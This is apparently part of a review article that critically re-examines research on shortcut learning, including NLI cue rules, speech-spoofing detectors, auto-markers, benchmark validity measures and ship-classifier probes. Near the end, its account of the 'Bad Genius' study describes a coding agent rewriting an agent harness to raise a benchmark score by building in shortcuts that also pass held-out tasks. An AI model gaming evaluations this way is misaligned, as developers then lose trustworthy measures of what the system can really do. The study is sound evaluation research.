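1. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from a sample of 5,000 pairs. Removing duplicates, repairing or rejecting faulty code and merging rules that covered much the same examples left 172.
2. Statistical tests kept rules that were associated with a label in one part of the sample and again in a part held back. Ravuru and Srivastava selected the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.
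3. A screening step looked at examples where the pattern was present but the label was not the one it usually goes with. It asked whether the classifier still predicted that label more often than when the pattern was absent. All ten rules passed, for both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining.
4. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The rule's own code confirmed the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label.
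5. A rule counted as exploited if the edits lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a statistically significant result.

Nine rules passed the last step on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15.0 points, and removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

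The strength of a correlation in the data did not predict these results well. The rule with the strongest association (an odds ratio of 10.01) applies when the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no". It failed on both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation does not guarantee that a model exploits it.

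That principle is right, but this rule is weak evidence for it. The average drop was 7.4 points, nearly the same as for negation, but it was not statistically significant because the test had only 27 pairs of examples, compared with 421 for negation. By the paper's estimate, a test of that size would detect an effect as large as the observed one only 34% of the time. Any pair of sentences that satisfies this rule also satisfies the negation rule, which BERT does exploit. The conclusion that RoBERTa is "immune" to three further rules is weak for a similar reason, since those tests used between 47 and 78 pairs.

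Some edits changed more than the pattern. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label (45 of 50 for MNLI and 49 of 50 for CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not). Some of the failures softened the meaning, such as by changing "never" to "rarely". A good model *should* be less sure of a contradiction after such an edit. If its predicted probability of contradiction rightly fell by 50 points on a tenth of the edits, that alone would lower the average by 5 points, a large part of the effect reported for negation.

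The edits also removed co-occurring patterns together, so each measured effect is an upper bound on what one pattern contributes. On CivilComments, all ten rules passed when GPT-4o removed patterns jointly. When it removed only one pattern, the rule for interjections no longer reached significance on BERT.

The test also does not establish that a pattern is spurious. The largest effect on CivilComments, a drop of 66.8 points in the probability of "toxic", came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so a model that ignored them would be a bad one. For film reviews, the procedure found that none of 13 testable rules about words like "excellent" and "terrible" was exploited, with average changes below 1 point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because such words express the sentiment that the model has to predict.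 Words that belong to the task thus had almost no effect in one dataset and the largest effect in the other, so the size of the effect cannot distinguish a spurious cue from a core feature, and someone still has to decide what the task is.

The rules did help repair the models. Retraining BERT's final layer on groups defined by nine of the rules raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%. This is close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand.

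### Silence in fake speech

Accuracy can also drop on new data because of ordinary domain shift, such as poorer recordings that would be harder for any model. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this effect from shortcut use in detectors of synthetic speech. Their causal graph distinguishes three influences on a recording. The first is the basic acoustic trace left by synthesis, which is the core feature. The second is the incidental effects of the particular software, such as the length of the silence before the first word. The third is telephone transmission and audio compression, which affect both real and fake speech.

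The incidental choices are a confounded cue because the way a recording was produced determines both its label and its silence. Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has a shortcut dependency if the incidental feature is associated with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation depends on that feature even when the basic fingerprint is held fixed. Domain shift, by contrast, is a change in transmission conditions.

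To test for the shortcut, they added four seconds of silence or white noise to the start or end of a recording. This should leave the fingerprint in the speech intact. They measured the damage as

$$\delta = \frac{C_{\text{edited}} - C_{\text{clean}}}{C_{\text{clean}}},$$

where C is a weighted cost of missed fakes and false alarms at a fixed threshold. Two of the detectors they compared had the same design and the same training recordings, from a 2019 benchmark. One received standard noise augmentation. The training of the other also included trimming silence at random, so that silence became a less dependable cue.

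Adding noise at the start of the fake recordings gave a δ of 65.95 for the standard detector and 0.42 for the one trained with trimming. Telephone compression gave the two detectors similar values, 0.81 and 0.68. Rubio and colleagues conclude that silence is a shortcut for the standard detector, while compression is a domain shift that affects both.

δ is enormous partly because its denominator is very small. The table converts the relative figures for leading noise back into costs, using the paper's rounded values. The 2021 benchmark contains speech from the same synthesis systems after transmission over telephone and internet lines.

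| Detector | Test data | Clean cost | δ | Cost after the edit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2019 | 0.004 | 65.95 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| With trimming | 2019 | 0.203 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Standard | 2021 | 0.302 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| With trimming | 2021 | 0.442 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

On the 2019 data, the standard detector's cost rises about three times as much as the other's, not 150 times, and after the edit the two detectors do about equally badly. The absolute increase in cost fell only from 0.26 to 0.20 between the 2019 and 2021 benchmarks, so the drop in δ from 65.95 to 0.67 makes the shortcut's effect appear to shrink more than it did. Rubio and colleagues attribute the drop in δ to changes in how the 2021 benchmark treats silence.

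The evidence for a shortcut holds after this correction. Adding noise to both real and fake recordings still sharply raised the standard detector's cost, but slightly lowered the cost for the detector trained with trimming. Training on a second collection of speech with the same differences in silence did not remove the problem either (δ = 18.83).

The paper does not state whether the four seconds of noise were added before or after recordings were cut to the roughly 4.04 seconds that the detectors receive. If noise was added to the start before the cut, almost no speech would remain, and the detector would fail because it had almost nothing to judge. Noise at the end is less likely to cause this problem, provided the cut keeps the beginning, and it also produced a large effect in the standard detector (δ = 44.25).

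Other edits damaged the core feature. Removing all sound below 2 kHz from real and fake recordings made every detector perform worse. Rubio and colleagues interpret this as the loss of genuine evidence rather than of a spurious cue, which is plausible because much of the information in speech lies in that range. But their evidence is that every detector got worse, which would also happen if they all relied on the same shortcut and the edit broke it, and that result would look like domain shift. The comparison between detectors works for silence because one of them had training designed to weaken that cue.

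### Irrelevant numbers and distraction

Some tests of mathematical reasoning add an irrelevant number to a word problem and measure how far accuracy falls. Suppose a bakery makes 48 rolls and sells 30, and the problem also mentions that the shop has been open for 12 years. The answer is still 18. A model that gets the original right and the new version wrong is not robust, but it may or may not be relying on a cue.

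Most school problems require every number they give, so it is reasonable to suspect that a model relies on the shortcut "use all the numbers", which fails when a number is irrelevant. But accuracy would also fall if the extra sentence just made the problem harder to follow, as the irrelevant passage in the experiment by Wang and colleagues probably did.

The specific wrong answers are more informative than the error rate. A model that uses the 12 should tend to answer 30 or 6, and changing the 12 to a 7 should move those answers to 25 or 11. There is no reason to expect this pattern if the model is merely distracted. A second control is to add a sentence of the same length without a number, because an equal fall in accuracy would mean that the number was not the problem.

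The direction of errors can also help show whether a model relies on a planted cue. In the supplementary experiment with six professions, Grunenwald and colleagues report that 25.6% of ERM's predictions followed the misleading gender cue, and they infer that gender mattered less when the text gave better evidence. But 29.4% of the predictions were wrong, so about 87% of the errors followed the cue. If three of the professions were mostly male and three mostly female, only 60% of random errors would follow it. Gender therefore seems to have influenced many of the errors, even though accuracy was fairly high.

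### Cues that are hard to edit

It is hard to change a patient's apparent age in a chest X-ray without also changing the signs of disease. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown and colleagues therefore changed the model instead of the image. They trained networks to predict both a disease and the patient's age, and varied the training so that some networks encoded age more strongly than others. If differences in performance between age groups grow or shrink with the strength of this encoding, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. In radiology and dermatology, the method also identified cases in which shortcut use did not explain the unfairness.

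This is an intervention, unlike a comparison of groups, but it has the same problem as an imperfect edit. Training a network to encode less about age may also make it lose information about signs of disease that are more common in old age. The X-ray generator of Ma and colleagues has a similar problem.

When researchers can change neither the input nor the model, they can only measure correlations. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, studied programs that mark language learners' spoken English. Better speakers tend to say more, so even human marks are related to the number of words. Word count becomes a concern when a program depends on it more than examiners do, because a learner could then raise the mark just by talking for longer.

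Gao and colleagues compared how strongly human and model marks correlated with length, using rank correlations. The correlation with the number of words was 0.659 for human marks and 0.872 for marks from ModernBERT, a fine-tuned text model. The correlation with speaking time was 0.450 for human marks and 0.705 for marks from a model that took audio as input. They conclude that both models rely too much on length.

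But a good marking program should exceed the human correlation anyway. Human marks contain some variation that nobody could predict from the answer, and this lowers their correlation with everything, including length. Suppose a program makes the best possible prediction of the human mark, in the sense of the smallest average squared error. Its errors must then be uncorrelated with the number of words, because otherwise it could use that number to reduce them. It follows that

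$$\rho(\hat{y}, z) = \frac{\rho(y, z)}{\rho(\hat{y}, y)}.$$

ModernBERT's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.758, so the formula gives 0.659 / 0.758 ≈ 0.87, almost exactly the observed value. For the audio model it gives 0.74, slightly more than the observed 0.705. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. The excess that Gao and colleagues found is therefore about what one would expect from a model that predicts human marks as well as it can. Such a model may well use length to predict the marks, but the excess does not measure how much it does.

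Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model not trained on this task, agreed with the human marks about as well as ModernBERT did (0.755), but its marks correlated less strongly with the number of words (0.733). A model can therefore reach that level of agreement without following length as closely as ModernBERT does.

Gao and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on the correlation between score and length. At a penalty weight of about 0.13, the correlation between ModernBERT's scores and the number of words matched that of the human marks, with little loss of agreement. The model may still not respond to length as an examiner would, since many decision rules produce the same correlation.

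Repeating part of a recorded spoken answer and checking whether the mark goes up would test this directly, but Gao and colleagues did not try it. They cite an older study of automated essay marking that used a similar edit, in which someone repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The program gave the essay the highest possible score, and the human reader gave it the lowest.

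## Do shortcut benchmarks agree with one another?

Researchers who propose a way to reduce reliance on spurious cues usually test it on a few standard benchmarks and report its worst-group accuracy on each. If those benchmarks measure the same ability, they should rank methods in roughly the same order. Bell and colleagues found that they often do not, and proposed a way to tell which benchmarks to trust.

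### Conflicting rankings

They began with published results from SubpopBench, a 2023 comparison of 22 training methods by Yang and colleagues. The methods' scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with their scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with their scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or dim light. The best method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting (DFR), was second worst on NICO++. DFR retrains only a network's final layer, on data with equal-sized groups.

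Bell and colleagues point out that saturation does not explain this, because the scores are similarly spread out on both benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. Noise might explain it, though. In their own runs, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on the worst group of NICO++, which match 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. Averages over three training runs would be multiples of 1/45 if the worst group had only 15 test images. One image would then change the score of a single run by 6.7 points, more than the standard deviation across methods. Even if scores on the two benchmarks were unrelated, a comparison of 22 methods would give a correlation of −0.42 or lower about one time in forty.

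Even results on a single benchmark can vary. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA came first on Waterbirds instead of DFR. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy there was 84.8% in their runs, but *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives it as 90.6%. The 5.8-point difference is larger than the standard deviation across all the methods in Bell and colleagues' runs (5.3 points).

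Rankings of language models can also disagree, even when they are based on the same questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own rankings with those from HELM, an existing collection of model results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that required free-text answers to match a label exactly, probably because the prompts had a different format.

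### Three requirements

Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- ERM must do worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- The benchmark must separate the methods. The measure here is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- It must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones, a property called convergent validity.

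The last requirement depends on deciding which benchmarks are similar. A shared topic may not be enough, since *BenchBrowser* (2026) reports that question sets relevant to the same skill sometimes rank models in opposite orders. Bell and colleagues instead compare benchmarks by how much the spurious correlation adds to the task's difficulty.

### Deriving K

This difficulty should depend on how often the cue and the label go together, how easily a network learns the cue, and how easily it learns the core feature. The usual statistic, mutual information, measures only the first. If two equally common classes each have their usual background in 95% of images, the mutual information between class and background is 0.71 bits, even if noise covers every background.

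Bell and colleagues therefore train two networks of the same design on the same data. One uses ERM and is free to exploit the correlation. For the other, the error on example i counts with weight

$$w_i = \frac{N}{N_{a_i, y_i}},$$

where N is the number of training examples and $N_{a_i, y_i}$ is the number with the same cue and label as example i. In the table of 1,600 rows used earlier, a row from a group of 640 gets a weight of 2.5, and a row from a group of 160 gets a weight of 10. Every group then counts as 1,600 rows, and the rule "answer Z" is right on only half the weighted data.

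They then ask which network better predicts the labels of the worst group in the test set. If the examples are independent, the probability that a network gives to all the correct labels together is the product of its probabilities for each one. K is the logarithm of the ratio between the two networks' products:

$$K = \log \frac{\prod_i p_{\text{RW}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\prod_i p_{\text{ERM}}(y_i \mid x_i)} = \sum_i \left[ \log p_{\text{RW}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_{\text{ERM}}(y_i \mid x_i) \right],$$

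where RW stands for the reweighted network. Suppose the worst group has two images. If ERM gives their correct labels probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and the reweighted network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, K is log 3 + log 4 ≈ 2.48, or 1.24 per image. A high K means that reweighting helps the worst group a great deal, and a K near zero means that it makes little difference.

As printed, the formula covers the whole group, so K would grow with the number of images. The published values are small enough that they are probably per-image averages. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means the reweighted network typically gave the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as ERM did.

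### Checking K

To check that K responds to the right things, Bell and colleagues altered existing datasets. K rose when they strengthened the correlation between label and cue in Waterbirds and CelebA. Adding noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, or replacing them with plain grey, made the cue less useful and lowered K. Adding noise to the birds made the core feature harder to use and raised K. Mutual information did not respond to either kind of noise. K changed little when they replaced reweighting with group DRO (the two versions had a correlation of 0.97) or varied the learning rate and batch size.

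Two further datasets served as controls. Citybirds uses the same procedure and group sizes as Waterbirds but places the birds in urban or rural scenes, so it should behave like Waterbirds. Both datasets had a K of 1.32. In Animals vs. Plants, the label is animal or plant and the supposed cue is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. The group sizes match those of Waterbirds, so label and region are just as strongly correlated, but a simple classifier could not identify the region better than chance. A network should therefore have little ability to use the correlation, and K was only 0.22.

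### Which benchmarks meet the requirements

To measure a benchmark's convergent validity, Bell and colleagues calculated how strongly the methods' scores on it correlated with those on every other benchmark. They then fitted a line to see how fast this correlation fell as the difference in K grew. A convergent validity score of 0.41 means the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

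| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
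| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

They judge that ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures meant to test reliance on backgrounds, fails all three requirements, and that MultiNLI (the MNLI sentence pairs discussed earlier) and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. But they set no numerical thresholds, and the spread across methods is only slightly larger for MetaShift, which passes, than for ImageNetBG.

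Animals vs. Plants also shows that meeting the first two requirements establishes little. It meets both, even though its designers made sure the correlation had no practical use. ERM's accuracy can differ between groups simply because some groups are smaller or harder.

The conclusion about ImageNetBG applies only to the SubpopBench version, which has no background labels, so methods that need groups used the nine object classes instead. If the classes are about the same size, reweighting by class changes almost nothing, so K must be near zero however much the network relies on backgrounds.

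The verdict on MultiNLI has a different weakness, which is that its score must depend on comparisons with image benchmarks. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the table, and a single comparison is not enough to fit a line. Yet Bell and colleagues say that K values from ResNet-50, their image network, and BERT, their text model, cannot be compared, and they leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for that reason. Ravuru and Srivastava also found direct evidence that BERT relies on negation in MultiNLI's sentence pairs, since removing it changed the model's predictions. Bell and colleagues say that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its designers did not intend, not the dataset.

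Waterbirds and its near-copy, Citybirds, have the two highest scores for convergent validity. Citybirds has the same K as Waterbirds and presumably similar scores for the methods, so comparing the two makes the line fitted for Waterbirds steeper. Each line is also fitted to only about nine points, so small differences between the convergent validity scores mean little.

Researchers still use the criticized benchmarks despite these findings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests a new method on MultiNLI and CelebA, among others. Bell and colleagues think nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, despite its good scores, because it treats gender as a binary that annotators can read from a face.

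### What K leaves out

Calculating K requires cue labels, both for reweighting and for choosing the worst group, and K was less able to detect the correlation when Bell and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the cues. K also depends on the model, partly by design. A network given only grey images cannot use colour, so its K should be low even if colour predicts the label.

Because K uses a logarithm, it depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose ERM gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on every image in the worst group, and the reweighted network gives it 0.10. With two classes, both networks get every image wrong, but K is 2.3 per image, almost as high as for CelebA.

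K also does not reflect the causal mechanism. With equal label noise, the label-generated and selected versions of Colored MNIST have the same distribution, so they should have the same K.

K can fail to detect reliance on a confounded cue. In the earlier example, where Y = X_c AND U and Z = U, a model that predicts "X_c AND Z" relies on the cue but makes no mistakes, even after the rows are reweighted. If both networks learn this rule, K is close to zero.

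### Choosing a method for new data

Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners calculate K for their own dataset and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. To test this, they treated each of eight datasets as new and compared this approach with two others. Averaging over all benchmarks selected group DRO, while averaging over only the valid ones selected ReSample, which balances the data by resampling.

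Using the closest benchmark to choose a method gave the best choice on four of the eight datasets and tied for best on a fifth. On MetaShift, however, the chosen method scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for ReSample. Averaged over the eight datasets, the chosen methods did only about 0.3 points better than group DRO and 0.5 points worse than ReSample. These results only weakly support matching benchmarks by K. Leaving out the invalid benchmarks looks slightly more useful, since ReSample beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, and by 0.7 points on average over all nine.

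### Other datasets as a test for shortcuts

Researchers without cue labels often test a model on another dataset for the same task, assuming that a model that relies on shortcuts will do badly there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for question answering. They used ten models trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. Five were among the most downloaded models of this kind, and the researchers trained the other five.

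They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, then by reliance on five known shortcuts. One shortcut is to pick an answer that appears near words from the question. Another is to pick the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question asks "who". For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those it could solve and those it could not, and measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first set to the second.

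The middle column of the table compares the two kinds of ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. The last column gives the average drop on the SQuAD shortcuts for RoBERTa-Large trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | τ with the ranking by shortcuts | Average drop after training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.28 |
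| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

Two of the five datasets were much worse guides to shortcut reliance than SQuAD's own validation set. Choosing a model by its score on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA would lead to T5-Large, whose average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the best model. That is 29% more, although the paper puts the difference at 23%. The best model scored highest on SearchQA, even though that dataset's τ was only 0.25, so a dataset that ranks models poorly overall can still identify the best one.

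Ten models form 45 pairs, and reversing one pair changes τ by about 0.04. TriviaQA's advantage over SQuAD is therefore only two or three pairs, while the gap between SQuAD and NaturalQuestions is about 14. SQuAD also has a built-in advantage because accuracy and reliance are both measured on its validation questions.

That measure compares different questions, so a drop may partly reflect a difference in difficulty. The largest drops, 10% to 17%, were for answer length. Štefánik and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly, and long answers are harder to match even for a model with no bias toward short ones.

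The last column suggests that one reason other datasets can fail as tests may be that they contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model can score well by using them. But this does not explain the whole pattern, since TriviaQA was the best guide to reliance even though training on it produced one of the two models with the largest drops. Štefánik and colleagues could not identify what makes a dataset good for training. They suspect that the unusual formatting of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affects their value as tests, because models may lose points for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

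### Correcting a network with few minority examples

Benchmarks such as Waterbirds come with cue labels for thousands of images, but Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how correction methods perform when data are scarce. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the label in 98% of images, which left 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. In the asymmetric version, the cue was unrelated to one class but strongly tied to the other, so there was only one minority group. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, was too small to resample.

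They trained one ResNet-18 network with ERM on each of the nine resulting versions, then applied five correction methods to each network. Two of the methods were DFR and group DRO. Another two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits images until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label.

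The table gives average group accuracy on test data, which is the mean of the four groups' accuracies. In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background. In Camelyon17, the label is whether a tissue image shows signs of cancer, and the cue is the colour cast that distinguishes images from two hospitals.

| Dataset | ERM | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
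|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions. But the five methods rank in exactly opposite orders on the two versions of Camelyon17, even though the task, cue and network design are the same. Some of the differences are under one point, so the exact reversal is partly luck, but RR-ClArC's fall from first to last is not small.

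The comparison also favours CFKD. Its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the correlation, while the other methods received only cue labels. DFR had to reuse training images that the network being corrected had usually learned to classify perfectly, although DFR's designers recommend setting separate images aside. The study is also not independent, because Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) had already extended CFKD in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*.

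Cue labels were also hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender tried to get them with SpRAy, a tool that groups images by heat maps of what the network responds to. SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine versions. On blond hair in CelebA, it tended to group the faces by background colour instead of gender.

Having only two validation images per minority group made it hard to choose between settings, even with correct labels. A model that is right on 40% of a minority group will classify both images correctly 16% of the time. Among 20 such models, at least one would get a perfect score 97% of the time if their errors were independent. A model that is right on 90% of the group would still miss at least one image 19% of the time.

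The experiments support this. For P-ClArC on asymmetric blond hair, validation accuracy was highest when the correction came after the network's first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it came after the sixth. On Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, so replacing the true labels with them should have made little difference. In the symmetric version, they differed from the true labels for only three of the 1,000 images, yet RR-ClArC's test accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. In the asymmetric version, P-ClArC's test accuracy fell from 85.2% to 76.2%. These changes of 7 to 9 points, which Delzer and Bender attribute mainly to unreliable model selection, are larger than many of the differences between methods that a benchmark is supposed to detect.

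## Checking a measure where the shortcut is known

On natural data, nobody knows how much a model relies on a cue, so measurements of that reliance can't be checked against a true value. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) makes this point about tests of language models' written reasoning, so it checks only how much the tests agree with one another. But measures can agree because they share an error. A designer who plants the cue knows much more about what a correct measurement would be.

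If repainting the hulls in photographs of ships changes 20% of a classifier's predictions, the classifier may rely on hull colour, or the repainting may have made the pictures look odd. It is also unclear whether 20% is a lot. Four controls help to answer both questions.

| Control | Expected reading | Error it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: a planted cue that the model is known to use | high | missing reliance that exists |
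| Null: a planted cue too weak for the model to learn | near zero | reporting reliance on any cue that someone edits |
| Placebo: an edit that changes nothing relevant | near zero | mistaking a reaction to editing for a reaction to the cue |
| Graded: cues of several known strengths | rises with strength | detecting reliance without being able to compare amounts |

The positive control needs evidence, independent of the measure, that the model relies on the cue, such as accuracy well below chance when the cue points to the wrong label. The null control applies the real edit to a model that has not learned the cue, while the placebo applies an irrelevant edit to the model under test. The null control can detect disruption that only the real edit causes, which a placebo can miss.

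### Swapping the parts of a ship

A ship's type depends mostly on its superstructure (the cranes, containers or piping above the deck), while hulls look much alike. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) measured how much classifiers depend on the hull. It splits each ship into hull and superstructure, then divides each part into thirds along the ship's length, giving six cells. A program replaces a set of cells with the same cells from another ship, the donor, stretched to fit the original outline. It tries all 2⁶ = 64 possible sets, including the empty one. A cell's influence is the probability that swapping it changes whether the classifier gives the ship's true type.

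Cutting and pasting leaves seams, which could change predictions regardless of the donor. Mohammad and Younis therefore subtract the effect of a placebo, which is the same swap with a donor of the same type. For the middle of the superstructure, subtracting the placebo effect of 0.177 lowers the influence from 0.284 to 0.107. Averaged over the six cells, the influence falls from 0.18 to 0.06, so about two thirds of the raw effect came from seams and ordinary differences between ships of one type. The correction assumes that seams affect predictions equally with both kinds of donor.

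For the positive controls, they gave each ship one of two labels based on its superstructure and tinted its hull red or blue. The colour matched the label in 90% of training images and was unrelated to it in the test set. They trained models with ERM and four correction methods, including DFR, which retrains only the final layer. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have been relying on the colour. In other versions, the cue was the background colour, a small watermark or a hull grafted from a particular donor. The table gives the share of correct predictions that changed when the program changed the cue.

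| Planted cue | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Hull colour | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Background colour | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Watermark | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Grafted hulls, three pairs of donors | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.09 to 0.15 |

Models with higher flip rates tended to have lower worst-group accuracy. The correlation was −0.97 across 35 models with colour or watermark cues and −0.94 across 45 models with grafted hulls.

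This agreement is partly guaranteed, because accuracy cannot fall unless predictions flip. Take 100 test images, each in one version with a helpful colour and one with a misleading colour. Suppose a model classifies 95 of the helpful versions and 42 of the misleading ones correctly, and the 42 are all images it also gets right in the helpful colour. Switching each image to its other colour then flips 53 of the 137 correct predictions, or 39%. The correlation therefore mainly confirms that the measurement works as intended.

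The same program planted the grafted cue and tested for it, so a high flip rate might mean only that the model had memorized two hulls. For one pair of donors, Mohammad and Younis also swapped in a third hull that the model had never seen. With that hull, ERM's flip rate fell from 0.79 to 0.23, and DFR's rose from 0.08 to 0.12. The remaining gap between ERM and DFR fits a general reliance on hulls, but it is small given standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06 between training runs.

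The watermark was the null control, and its flip rates were close to zero, as expected. But the rate fell from 0.08 with ERM to 0.02 with DFR, which suggests that ERM had learned the watermark slightly, since otherwise DFR should have had nothing to correct. A cleaner control would assign the same watermark at random during training, so that there is nothing to learn from it.

The graded control used photographs of cars. ERM's flip rate was 0.82 for a strong cue, 0.30 for a medium one and 0.05 for a weak one. The rates fall in the expected order, but the cues differed in kind as well as strength. The strong cue coloured all the painted parts of the car and matched the label in 95% of training images. The medium cue coloured the background and matched in 90%, and the weak cue was a corner watermark that matched in 85%. Their opacity also differed. We therefore cannot tell from these rates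 how the measure responds when only the strength of the correlation changes. The cohorts of Zech and colleagues, which differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals, are a better model for a test that varies only that strength.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Mohammad and Younis then applied the method to a classifier for 26 types of ship. The hull accounted for 46% of the total corrected influence. They caution that the planted cues show that the measure correctly orders known amounts of reliance, but don't make it a ground truth on natural data, where cues are messier. They trust the direction of a comparison but not a gap of 0.03 to 0.05.

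The 46% also does not mean that the hull misleads the classifier. When they replaced the hull with one from another type and kept the superstructure, the classifier gave the true type in 73% of 476 cases and the new hull's type in 4.8%. Some types may also have distinctive hulls, in which case a good classifier should use them.

Another limitation is that the planted cues validated a raw flip rate, whereas the 46% is a share of corrected influence. One of the training methods is close to a positive control for that share. It replaced the hull with one from another ship in half the training images and kept the label, which should teach a model to ignore hulls. The hull's share did not fall (0.408, compared with 0.394 for ERM), and neither did its uncorrected influence. The training may have failed, or the measure may not register this kind of change on natural ships, and the planted cues cannot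 be used to tell which.

### Five balanced features in a set of ledgers

Photographs are hard to edit without changing something else. With generated documents, a designer can calculate exactly how much each cue reveals about the right answer and check that an edit doesn't change that answer. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to agents. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that controls what it stores and retrieves and how it uses tools. Developers can have a coding agent rewrite the harness to raise a benchmark score. The new harness may contain a shortcut, such as opening files with short names first, that works throughout the benchmark, including its held-out tasks.

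Their test set, Syn-Ledger, has 320 arithmetic questions. Each question comes with twelve ledger documents. Two of these, the evidence, contain the amounts needed, and the other ten are distractors. Five features of a document can serve as cues: its file name, its folder depth, its rank in search results, the position of the key records within it, and its file format. Each feature has a favourable level, such as a short file name, and an unfavourable one.

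Zhu and colleagues first balanced the features. In each question, one evidence document and five distractors share a combination of feature levels, and the other evidence document and five distractors have the opposite level of every feature. Over a block of 32 questions, the first evidence document has each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations once. Each combination therefore occurs twice among the 64 evidence documents and ten times among the 320 distractors. A document has a 2 in 12 chance of being evidence whatever its features, so no feature or combination of features is a cue.

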